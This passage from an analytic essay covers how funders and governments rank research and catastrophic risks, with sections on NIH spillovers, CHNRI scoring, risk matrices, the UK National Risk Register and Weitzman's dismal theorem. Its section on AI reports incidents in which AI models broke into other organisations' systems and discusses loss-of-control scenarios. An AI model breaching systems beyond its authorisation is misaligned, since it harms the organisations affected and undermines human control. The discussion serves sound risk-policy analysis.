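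An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about zero to 5.3, so the effect's size is quite uncertain. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) reported 3.1, based on an earlier draft. Azoulay's team estimate that the same $10 million would lead to roughly $23 million in drug sales. Sales measure what companies earn, which can be very different from how much patients' health improves.

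About half of the patents were in a different disease area from the one that received the grant. In separate estimates based on the windfalls, $10 million produced 1.4 extra patents in the same area and 2.2 in others. Estimates based on ordinary changes in funding were 2.7 and 2.3, so a large part of the benefit goes to other areas, but the evidence doesn't show that most of it does. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study of 365,000 grants, which found no significant difference between grants labelled as basic and applied grants in how often they contributed to patents.

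These spillovers weaken the case for matching each disease's budget to its burden. HIV research, for example, helped scientists develop drugs for hepatitis C. But supporters of almost any research programme can point to benefits in other fields. Anyone using spillovers to justify spending more on AIDS than on depression would need evidence that AIDS research produces more of them, which an average across all diseases can't provide.

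### Peer review and partial lotteries

The same study tested how well reviewers could rank similar applications. Among 8,704 funded grants close to the payline, a better rank did not predict significantly more publications, patents, or patents on approved drugs. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a study by Li and Agha that found better scores went with better results across all funded grants. These findings suggest that reviewers can separate strong proposals from weaker ones but have little basis for choosing between two that are nearly equal. Both studies could observe results only for funded applications, so they provide less evidence about how well reviewers identify the worst ones.

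In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the clearly strong applications, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20. Reviewers agree that ten are outstanding and 50 are not good enough. The other 40 enter a draw for the remaining ten grants, so each has a 25% chance.

Using a lottery to decide close cases saves reviewers from arguing over differences they cannot detect, and it stops reputation or personal connections from settling the choice. It also makes the grants easier to evaluate, because the funder can compare winners with similar applicants who lost the draw. The main risk is that reviewers put too many applications in the draw to avoid a difficult judgement. A lottery also cannot divide money between depression research and cancer research, because someone has to set those budgets before the draw.

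### Scoring research ideas with the CHNRI method

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a scoring method for choosing among research ideas before anyone has written a full proposal. The initiative aimed to help poorer countries, whose diseases received little of the world's research money. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* (2026) reports that more than 200 published studies have used the method.

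The organisers first define the population, the diseases, the region, the time available and how much risk the funder will accept, as Rudan (2016) explains in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. Experts then suggest research ideas, which can be studies of how common a disease is, how to deliver existing treatments, how to improve them or how to invent new ones. Listing all four kinds keeps the exercise from favouring new inventions when better delivery might save more lives.

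A larger group of experts scores each idea on a set of criteria. Rudan lists five standard criteria: whether researchers can answer the question, whether the result would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether a health system could deliver it, how much of the burden it could remove, and whether it would reduce inequality. People outside the research community may give some criteria more weight than others.

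In this invented example, experts answer each question "yes" (1 point), "unsure" (0.5) or "no" (0). If four of ten experts say yes, two are unsure and four say no, the score is (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5, or 50 out of 100. An expert who leaves a question blank does not count in the total. The table compares research on a new pneumonia vaccine with a study of how to train village health workers to recognise pneumonia.

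| Criterion | Training study | New vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 90 | 50 |
| Effective | 70 | 60 |
| Deliverable | 80 | 50 |
| Burden it could remove | 40 | 90 |
| Fairer health | 80 | 60 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **72** | **62** |
| **Score with 60% weight on burden and 10% on each of the others** | **56** | **76** |

Changing only the weights reverses the order. The first set could suit a health ministry that needs results within five years, and the second could suit a foundation that can wait 20 years for a large gain.

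CHNRI needs little data, which makes it practical for countries with poor health records. *Research Options for Controlling Zoonotic Disease in India, 2010–2015* notes that using many scorers limits the influence of any one person's biases. It does not remove biases that most scorers share. In *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, an exercise in Afghanistan, the same group of experts suggested the questions and later scored them, so a field with many experts in the group could have had an advantage.

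Averaging the criteria can also give a high score to research that cannot answer its question, even though such research will produce no treatment, however much good the treatment would do. With equal weights, an idea that scores 0 for answerability and 100 for everything else would get 80, more than either idea in the table. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage would avoid this.

The standard criteria also leave out the cost of the research. If the training study costs $1 million and the vaccine $200 million, a funder needs to know how much health each would produce per dollar. A CHNRI score measures how optimistic the experts are, so dividing it by the cost would not give that figure. The method is therefore better for making a shortlist than for dividing a budget.

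### Estimating the expected benefit of a programme

Expert panels that assess US energy research programmes use a more demanding method. They estimate the chance that a programme will succeed and what success would be worth under different future conditions.

Suppose a $100 million programme aims to develop a cheaper battery, which would be worth $2 billion if energy prices are high and $400 million if they are low. The panel thinks these are equally likely, so success is worth $1.2 billion on average. The programme has a 40% chance of success, but private companies have a 15% chance of developing the same battery without it. The programme's expected benefit is therefore

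(0.40 − 0.15) × $1.2 billion = $300 million,

or three times its cost. A panel that forgot about the private companies would get $480 million.

Panels can also assess a project in stages. A panel that judges only whole projects would reject much research that is worth starting. Suppose another project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing a benefit of $800 million. Its expected benefit is $80 million, so a panel that has to accept or reject the whole project should reject it. But if the first $10 million would show whether the project will succeed, the funder can pay for that stage and stop if the result is bad. The expected net benefit is then 0.1 × ($800 million − $90 million) − $10 million = $61 million.

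Panels need to estimate each programme's probability of success, how widely people would use the results and what others would do without public money. They can state these assumptions so that others can dispute them. But engineers who know a technology well enough to judge its chances often work on it and may be too optimistic. A panel also can't list discoveries that nobody expects, so its estimate will usually omit the spillovers that Azoulay's team found. This omission disadvantages exploratory research more than a programme with one clear goal.

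### Treating research as an investment portfolio

Investors often combine shares that do not rise and fall together, so that gains on some can offset losses on others. Dividing a research budget among fields can have the same effect. Suppose research field A has an average return of 10 and a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, of 6. Field B has an average return of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. If their results are unrelated, putting half the budget into each field gives an average return of 8 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, which is lower than either field's alone.

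Mean-variance optimisation extends this to many fields. It chooses the budget shares w that maximise

Σ wᵢμᵢ − λ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ,

where μᵢ is the average return of field i, σᵢⱼ measures how far the returns of fields i and j vary together, and λ is how strongly the funder dislikes variation. The budgets with the highest average return for each level of variation form the "efficient frontier".

Bisias, Lo and Watkins (2012), in *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier*, applied portfolio theory to NIH funding for seven groups of diseases. They defined the return on research as the later fall in years of life lost, converted to money using GDP per person and divided by the original funding. Research takes time to affect deaths, so for each group they chose the delay, between 9 and 16 years, that best fitted the data. They estimated that dividing the budget differently could raise the average return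 by 89% to 119% without increasing its variation.

These gains are probably much too optimistic. Heart, lung and blood research had an average return of 9.8, but the calculation attributes the whole fall in heart disease deaths to research, and a decline in smoking would also have reduced them. Research on the brain and nervous system had a return of −1.7, mostly because deaths from dementia rose. Taken literally, a negative return means that the research caused deaths. The researchers also note that a cure for one disease lets people live long enough to die of another, which makes research on the second disease look worse.

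Such errors can have large effects on the recommended budgets. One budget on the frontier gave 42% to cancer, 32% to heart, lung and blood diseases, 27% to child health and nothing to the other four groups. The budget with the least variation gave 58% to mental health. Mental illness causes much more disability than recorded death, so its years of life lost barely change, and the method treats it as a safe investment. Bisias and colleagues called the zero allocations impractical and tried penalising large departures from the existing budget. The results are more believable, but partly because the penalty assumes that the existing budget is about right.

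The history is also too short to estimate so many quantities reliably. Seven groups require seven average returns and 28 measures of how the returns vary. The researchers had returns for only 24 years, and each return covered a five-year period that overlapped with others. They also assumed that doubling a field's budget doubles its benefit, although they expect diminishing returns in practice.

A public research funder may not want to reduce variation anyway. Suppose a safe project always averts 100 DALYs, while a risky one has a 1% chance of averting 20,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The risky project averts 200 on average, but mean-variance optimisation penalises it for the rare success as well as the usual failure. A funder that backed 500 independent risky projects would avert 100,000 DALYs on average, compared with 50,000 from 500 safe ones, and would do worse than the safe choice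 only about one time in eight.

The history of HIV shows why past returns are a weak guide to breakthroughs. According to Nimgaonkar and colleagues, yearly deaths from HIV/AIDS in the United States fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, largely because research had produced effective drugs. Bisias and colleagues left HIV out of their main results because its returns were so extreme that they would have distorted estimates of future returns. Excluding an outlier is reasonable, but this one was among the most successful research programmes in the data. Their figures for HIV deaths begin in 1987, so a funder using this method in the early 1980s would have had no past returns to justify studying the new disease.

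## Placing hazards on a national risk register

Emergency planners have to prepare for events with little or no recent history. The UK Government lists the most serious ones in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. Its 95 entries consist of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

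The entries are all acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response, such as floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. The government assesses chronic risks, long-running pressures such as climate change, in a separate document.

### From a hazard to a place on the matrix

UK officials choose which risks to include by consulting experts inside and outside government. A cyber attack on a water company is one of the new entries in 2026. Each risk is assigned to the department that deals with the subject from day to day. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that this lead department estimates the risk's likelihood and impact and must make sure that plans exist.

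The department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the hazard after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the scenario for a cyber attack on a water company. An attacker installs destructive software on the computers that run the company's equipment, so the company can no longer monitor or control the equipment. Recovery could take several months.

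Every entry uses this kind of scenario so that officials don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance to departments that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. The guidance also tells departments to base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent.

Next, the department estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once. For accidents and natural hazards, it looks five years ahead and uses data and models. For attacks, it looks only two years ahead because threats change faster, and it weighs the attackers' intent against their ability and the target's weaknesses. The estimate covers only this scenario, so minor attacks on water companies could be almost certain even if this one is unlikely.

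The department then scores the impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, the environment, security and international relations. The most severe effects drive the overall score. Expert panels, each with an independent chair, challenge the results. Officials also rate their confidence in each score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition explains that the register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's position on a five-by-five matrix.

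| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions |

The bands for deaths and costs come from the 2023 edition, which also gave the top score to events with more than 2,000 casualties. The water attack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact.

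The labels for these bands can confuse readers. The government's guide calls a 5–25% chance of a pandemic "high", but British intelligence analysts' standard term for the same range is "highly unlikely". The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that the top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely.

### Expected deaths and matrix scores

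The matrix does not rank hazards by expected loss. These invented hazards, all with a five-year window, show how far the two can differ.

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| B | 10% | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
| C | 30% | 150 | 5 | 3 | 45 |

A causes five times as many expected deaths as B, but B looks much more serious on the register because both have the top impact score and B is three steps higher on likelihood. This happens mainly because the impact scale stops at 1,000 deaths. Each band for deaths is about five times as high as the one below it, so if the scale continued in the same way, a million deaths would score 9.

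In 2026, for example, the government raised its impact score for a water supply failure to 5, after further analysis of the effects on essential services. That put it in the same cell as a pandemic, with a likelihood of 5–25%. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. If half did and 2.5% of them died, as in the 2023 scenario, about 860,000 people in a population of 69 million would die. A water supply failure could be terrible and still kill far fewer people.

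The different time windows also distort comparisons. An attack with a 4% chance of happening within two years scores 3 for likelihood. If the danger stays constant, the chance of an attack over five years is 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 10%, and a flood with a 10% chance over five years would score 4. The shorter window makes sense for updating the assessment, but officials could convert both kinds of risk to a yearly rate before plotting them.

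A hazard's position also depends on how officials divide the list into entries. The register has separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water flooding. If each had an independent 20% chance of occurring, each would score 4 for likelihood. A single entry for flooding would score 5, because the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. For some sensitive risks, the government instead plots the average score of a group, so an attack that scores 5 for impact and another that scores 1 would both appear as a 3.

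### Cox's results on risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that problems like these affect risk matrices more generally. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

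Under the British bands, hazards with the same scores can differ widely in expected deaths. A hazard that scores 3 on both likelihood and impact could have a 1% chance of killing 41 people (0.41 expected deaths) or a 5% chance of killing 200 (10 expected deaths), a 24-fold difference. A hazard can also score higher than another but have fewer expected deaths. One with a 6% chance of killing 50 people scores higher on likelihood than one with a 4% chance of killing 190, and the same on impact, but has 3 expected deaths rather than 7.6.

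Cox's most damaging result is that when hazards become rarer as they become more severe, a risk matrix can give a higher rating to a hazard with a lower expected loss. In his example, losses run from 0 to 1, and a hazard with probability p causes a loss of 0.75 − p. A two-by-two matrix divides both probability and loss at 0.5. A hazard with p = 0.1 causes a loss of 0.65, so it is rated "medium" because its loss is high and its probability is low. A hazard with p = 0.375 causes a loss of 0.375, so it is low on both scales and is rated "low". The expected loss is 0.065 for the first hazard and 0.14 for the second.

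The matrix reverses every such pair in the example, because every "low" hazard has an expected loss above 0.125 and every "medium" hazard has one below it. An official who used this matrix to choose the larger risk would do worse than one who tossed a coin. Real hazards don't lie on such a neat line, but very severe disasters tend to be rarer than mild ones, so national registers are exposed to this kind of error.

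### The register as a planning tool

The government defends the register as a tool for preparing for hazards, not for dividing up money. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* calls it a planning tool and says it is not meant to predict events. Many hazards have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or power cuts, and the government builds stockpiles and response teams that can deal with those consequences whatever the cause.

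Suppose five independent hazards each have a 5% chance of cutting off a city's water within five years. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The city should probably store bottled water, and it can decide to do so without knowing which hazard is most likely. But it needs to know how many people would lose their supply and for how long, and a detailed scenario can show this better than an average can.

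This argument defends the scenarios well, but the matrix less well. The government says that its consistent scales let users "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and it bases its list of the most significant risks on likelihood and impact. Someone who uses the scores to choose between preventing hazard A and preventing hazard B will get the order wrong. Even a perfect ranking by expected loss wouldn't settle the choice, because it would leave out what prevention costs and how well it works. Alan Williams made the same objection to burden-of-disease rankings.

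### Frequency and money in Switzerland

Switzerland's national risk analysis comes closer to measuring expected loss. The Federal Office for Civil Protection and its experts estimate how often each scenario is likely to occur and assess its damage on 12 indicators, including deaths, lost economic output, damaged ecosystems and loss of confidence in the state. They convert the damage into Swiss francs to compare hazards by frequency and total cost. In the 2020 analysis, a long winter electricity shortage and an influenza pandemic were among the largest risks.

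With an invented value of 5 million francs per death, hazard A would cause 5 trillion francs of damage about once in 5,000 years, an average of 1 billion a year. Hazard B would cause 10 billion about once in 50 years, an average of 200 million a year. The Swiss method therefore ranks A above B. It also requires putting a price on things like public confidence. People may reasonably dispute that price, but they can see it and test how much it affects the result. An impact score of 4 or 5 involves similar judgements that are harder to see.

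The method has two important gaps. Analysts can't estimate the frequency of deliberate attacks from past records, as they can for floods, so they rate how plausible an attack is instead. That rating can't be multiplied by the damage to give an expected loss. They also describe each hazard at three levels of severity but assess the risk using the middle one, so the comparison excludes the most extreme version. If most of a hazard's expected loss comes from its extremes, as with the simulated pandemics described earlier, the true loss could be several times the published figure.

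### The pandemic scenario before COVID-19

The British register had rated a pandemic among the country's most serious risks for years before 2020. The problem was the scenario used to score that risk, so a better ranking would have done little to help with COVID-19.

That scenario described an influenza-like illness. According to the 2025 register, officials assumed that a plan for influenza would mostly work for other diseases that spread easily through the air. The 2017 edition had a separate scenario for new infectious diseases, which was based on the SARS outbreak and involved several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 was a new coronavirus like SARS, but it spread through the whole population like influenza. Both scenarios were plausible, but neither required anyone to plan for a SARS-like disease that spread as widely as influenza.

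The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised reliance on a single scenario, and found that officials had planned mainly to cope with large numbers of sick and dying people rather than to prevent the disease from spreading. The country therefore had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could expand quickly. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and considering how risks combine, what could prevent them and how they would affect vulnerable people.

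By then the government had already changed the pandemic scenario. The 2023 version covers any respiratory pathogen, known or unknown, and does not assume a transmission route. According to the Cabinet Office, 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die in this scenario, and the emergency lasts at least nine months. The government now plans for all five routes by which diseases spread and has held its largest ever national pandemic exercise.

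These are improvements, but the 2026 register still uses a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, so the government has only partly met the inquiry's main request. It acknowledges in its guide that the share of the population who fall ill could be above or below half. A planner could also test each plan against several diseases. A stock of antiviral drugs, for instance, might work well against one disease and be useless against another, whereas good hospital ventilation would help against most of them.

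The choice of scenario also affects the stated probability. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over five years, while the register gives 5–25%. The agency and the register may define a pandemic differently. On the exceedance curve described earlier, the five-year chance is about 28% for a pandemic that kills at least 1 million people worldwide and 19% for one that kills at least 10 million, so only the second would fall within the register's 5–25% band.

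### AI in British risk assessments

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when the government listed a few examples of its possible harms but did not score the risk. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and called for a national security sub-committee to track the risk, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The 2026 register, which Jones presented to Parliament as a minister, still has no separate entry for AI.

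The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) treats AI as one of 26 chronic risks. Officials assigned none of them a probability because they thought probabilistic methods work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks could worsen one another.

The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud and a possible arms race between countries. It also links AI to the acute risks of more sophisticated cyber attacks and of biological weapons designed with the help of advanced systems. It does not discuss AI systems that act outside human control.

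This approach avoids inventing a number, but it leaves officials with no way to compare AI with climate change or antibiotic resistance, or to check later whether they judged the risk from AI correctly. The analysis is also meant as a snapshot, whereas the government can update entries in the main register at any time. It plans a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be a long wait for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

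AI affects the acute risks in the 2026 register indirectly, because each department has to show how chronic risks, including AI, make its hazards worse. The department responsible for water, for example, would need to consider whether AI lets less skilled attackers break into a water company. If AI raised the two-year chance of a successful attack from 4% to 12%, the likelihood score would rise from 3 to 4. But a rise from 6% to 24% would leave the score at 4, even though a successful attack had become four times as likely.

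Dividing AI's effects among other entries also makes their total hard to see. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the chance of 20 different disasters that would each cost £5 billion. It then adds 20 × 0.01 × £5 billion = £1 billion to the expected loss, perhaps without changing any entry's score. No department would have reason to notice, because each oversees only a twentieth of the increase.

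The government assesses loss of control in a third place, the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the department's register already includes them. He gave no likelihood or impact for these scenarios and did not promise to add them to the national register.

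### The case for and against a separate AI entry

Opponents of a separate entry can point out that the register is meant to cover common consequences, not every cause. If an AI system shut down a water company, engineers would need the same spare parts and tankers as after a human attack. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI has not created new kinds of cyber attack but lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses at much greater speed and scale. On this view, AI belongs in the existing cyber entries, and a new entry would count the same harm twice.

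A loss-of-control scenario would also be hard to score. The usual method for attacks starts with the intent of a hostile group, while the method for accidents relies on data from past events. An AI system that breaks into computers while pursuing a task fits neither very well. Officials would have to choose between the two-year and five-year windows. Their estimate might look as solid on the matrix as the one for floods, even though it would rest on far less evidence.

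But the register already separates some hazards by cause. The 2025 edition has separate entries for physical and cyber attacks on gas infrastructure. It also has an entry for the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory, although that could lead to the same outbreak as a natural infection. The Cabinet Office's rule is to add a scenario to an existing risk if the scenario would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. I think loss of control passes this test. Someone would have to find out where copies of the system were running, decide who could order a company to shut it down, and keep essential services going if they depended on it. A plan for criminal hackers would probably cover little of this.

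ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. In a statement on such incidents, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called for clear plans for responding when AI systems behave unexpectedly. These events fell far short of a national emergency, so they are weak evidence of how likely a much worse event is. But they show that a loss of control can be a sudden event that needs a quick response, which fits the government's definition of an acute risk.

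The government has since promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and to look at how organisations could report incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans had no timetable and put no obligation on AI developers. An entry in the register would not create such an obligation either, but it would give one department a named scenario to plan for, let outside experts examine that scenario, and show local responders what they might face.

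I think the government should add an AI entry to the register, limited to an event it can describe in detail, such as AI agents that spread to outside computers and disrupt payments for a week. If the evidence can't support a single likelihood score, officials could publish a range across several bands. They apparently did this for the new entry on digital failure, whose likelihood Infosecurity Magazine reports as anywhere from 1% to over 25%. An AI entry would not measure the total risk from AI, because the rules for a reasonable worst case would exclude the most extreme outcomes, and the matrix would give human extinction the same impact score as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

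### RAND's assessment of global catastrophes

The United States has tried assessing extreme outcomes separately. A 2022 law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, required the government to assess events that could seriously set back or end human civilisation. RAND, an American research institute, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

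The evidence for these six hazards is very uneven. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt and large asteroids strike, although nobody has recorded the effects of either on a modern society. AI has no comparable record. RAND's researchers described how it could worsen other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave people with little power over their own future. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

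Unlike the British register, this assessment covers extreme outcomes and lists AI as a separate hazard rather than as a factor in the others. But it can't provide an expected loss for AI that a budget office could compare with the one for asteroids. The law also called for a strategy to protect civilians in such catastrophes. Officials can do much of that work without a probability for each hazard, since emergency food supplies would help after either a volcanic winter or a nuclear war. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe does less to protect against the other hazards on the list, so the case for funding it depends much more on how likely that catastrophe is.

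## Valuing catastrophes with small or unknown probabilities

Officials deciding whether to spend money on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened have to guess both its probability and the size of the loss. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner tried multiplying the two for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. A few people feared its collisions would create a strange form of matter that could destroy the Earth.

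### The collider calculation

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) sets out and criticises Posner's figures. Posner valued the benefits of the research at $250 million a year, a number he admitted was arbitrary. The discounted total over ten years was $2.1 billion, compared with $1.7 billion to build and run the machine. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, or 1 in a million over ten years.

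For the loss, he valued each of six billion lives at $50,000, which gives $300 trillion. He doubled this to allow for future generations, and discounting reduced the total to $500 trillion. The net benefit was therefore

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion,

and Posner suggested that the collider might not be worth running.

Johnson repeated the calculation with a research benefit of $350 million a year and a value of $35,000 per life, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He changed two inputs at once, and his total loss of $180 trillion seems to leave out Posner's doubling for future generations. But the lower value per life is enough by itself to make the result positive. With the doubling restored and Posner's research benefit, the total loss is about $350 trillion and the collider produces a gain of $50 million. It breaks even at $40,000 per life, and nobody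 could show that Posner's $50,000 is a better guess than $40,000.

Other values give more extreme results. At $5 million per life, a typical figure from American wage studies, the six billion people then alive were worth $30 quadrillion, and the expected loss rises from $0.5 billion to $30 billion. If the loss is infinite, the experiment can't be justified even at a one in a trillion chance of disaster. At the other extreme, Johnson points out that American courts award damages to grieving relatives but nothing for death itself, so a disaster that left no relatives might count as no loss at all. He concludes that benefit-cost analysis is little help in such cases. That is fair for this collider, whose ordinary benefits barely exceed its costs, but the analysis of a project with a wider margin could tolerate much larger errors.

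The probability was at least as uncertain as the loss. Johnson describes how physicists changed their reasons for believing that colliders could not make dangerous black holes. In 1999 they argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make black holes. New theories in 2001 implied that the Large Hadron Collider might make them. By 2003 physicists argued instead that such black holes would evaporate, but the laboratory stopped relying on this argument after a respected physicist questioned it. A third argument, from 2008, used observations of dense old stars.

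These changes don't show that the colliders were dangerous, but a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the arithmetic in *Probing the Improbable*. In an invented example, a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

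### The arithmetic of fat tails

Posner used a single loss, but most hazards can be mild or severe. The average then depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. The simplest fat-tailed distribution is a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is

(m / x)^a,

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the exponent. The average loss is m × a / (a − 1) if the exponent is above 1.

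| Exponent | Chance of a loss over 100 times the minimum | Share of the average from those losses | Average loss, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 10% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 63% | 11 |
| 1 or below | 1% or more | – | Infinite |

If the exponent is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely. Losses between $1 million and $2 million add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $2 billion, or between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included.

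Real losses have a limit, but the estimated average loss may depend mostly on where the analyst sets that limit. With an exponent of 0.5, capping losses at a million times the minimum gives an average of about 2,000 times the minimum. Raising the cap to 100 million times the minimum gives an average of about 20,000 times the minimum.

Ordinary data are rarely enough to determine how fat the tail is. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrates this with the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fits a fat-tailed power law and a thin-tailed normal curve to the same two judgements, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% under the power law and about 7 in 10 million under the normal curve, a 20,000-fold difference, though the curves agree over the range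 that scientists know best. He calls any such curve-fitting little more than speculation.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when knowledge is limited and can make expected harm unbounded. He called this result the dismal theorem.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. People consume 1 unit now and an uncertain amount C later. The poorer they are, the more an extra unit is worth to them. Its value, called marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η measures their aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone who has lost nine-tenths of their consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much as before.

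People know the average growth in consumption but not its spread, meaning how far growth could be from that average. They have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Before seeing any data, they consider very large spreads unlikely but possible.

Uncertainty about the spread of outcomes fattens the tail. Suppose outcomes follow a normal curve whose standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of an outcome more than 9 units below the average is then about 0.07%, compared with 0.003% for a single normal curve with the same overall variance. When Weitzman averages over every possible spread, the normal curve becomes a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law.

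The next step is to compare how fast disasters become less likely with how fast they become worse. The power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so a fall to a hundredth counts as twice as large as a fall to a tenth. Suppose η is 2 and each doubling in the size of a fall, measured this way, makes it 1,000 times less likely.

| Consumption falls to | Relative likelihood | Value of an extra unit | Likelihood × value |
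|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 million | 100 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 10 quadrillion | 10 million |

The probability falls steadily, but the value of an extra unit grows ever faster and eventually outpaces that fall, so the average over all outcomes is infinite. More data would delay the point at which the growth outpaces the fall, but no finite amount would prevent it.

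Strictly, expected marginal utility is the quantity that becomes infinite. It measures how much people would give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman does not believe that anyone would give up an infinite amount, so he makes the answer finite by adding a level of consumption below which people die. He derives that level from a number similar to the value of a statistical life, and his theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as this number does.

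He thought the same reasoning might apply to about half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems". The reasoning does not apply where the possible loss is limited to one part of the economy, or where people know a great deal about the probabilities, as with large asteroids.

### Bounded losses and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not hold for many uncertain situations. He developed the case in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, with the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay this even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Since no society would, he treats zero consumption as extremely bad but not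 infinitely so.

Nordhaus also thinks evidence can limit the tail. Ice cores record past temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and because each affects the other, a simple comparison overstates how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. He uses that overestimate, about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, as an upper limit.

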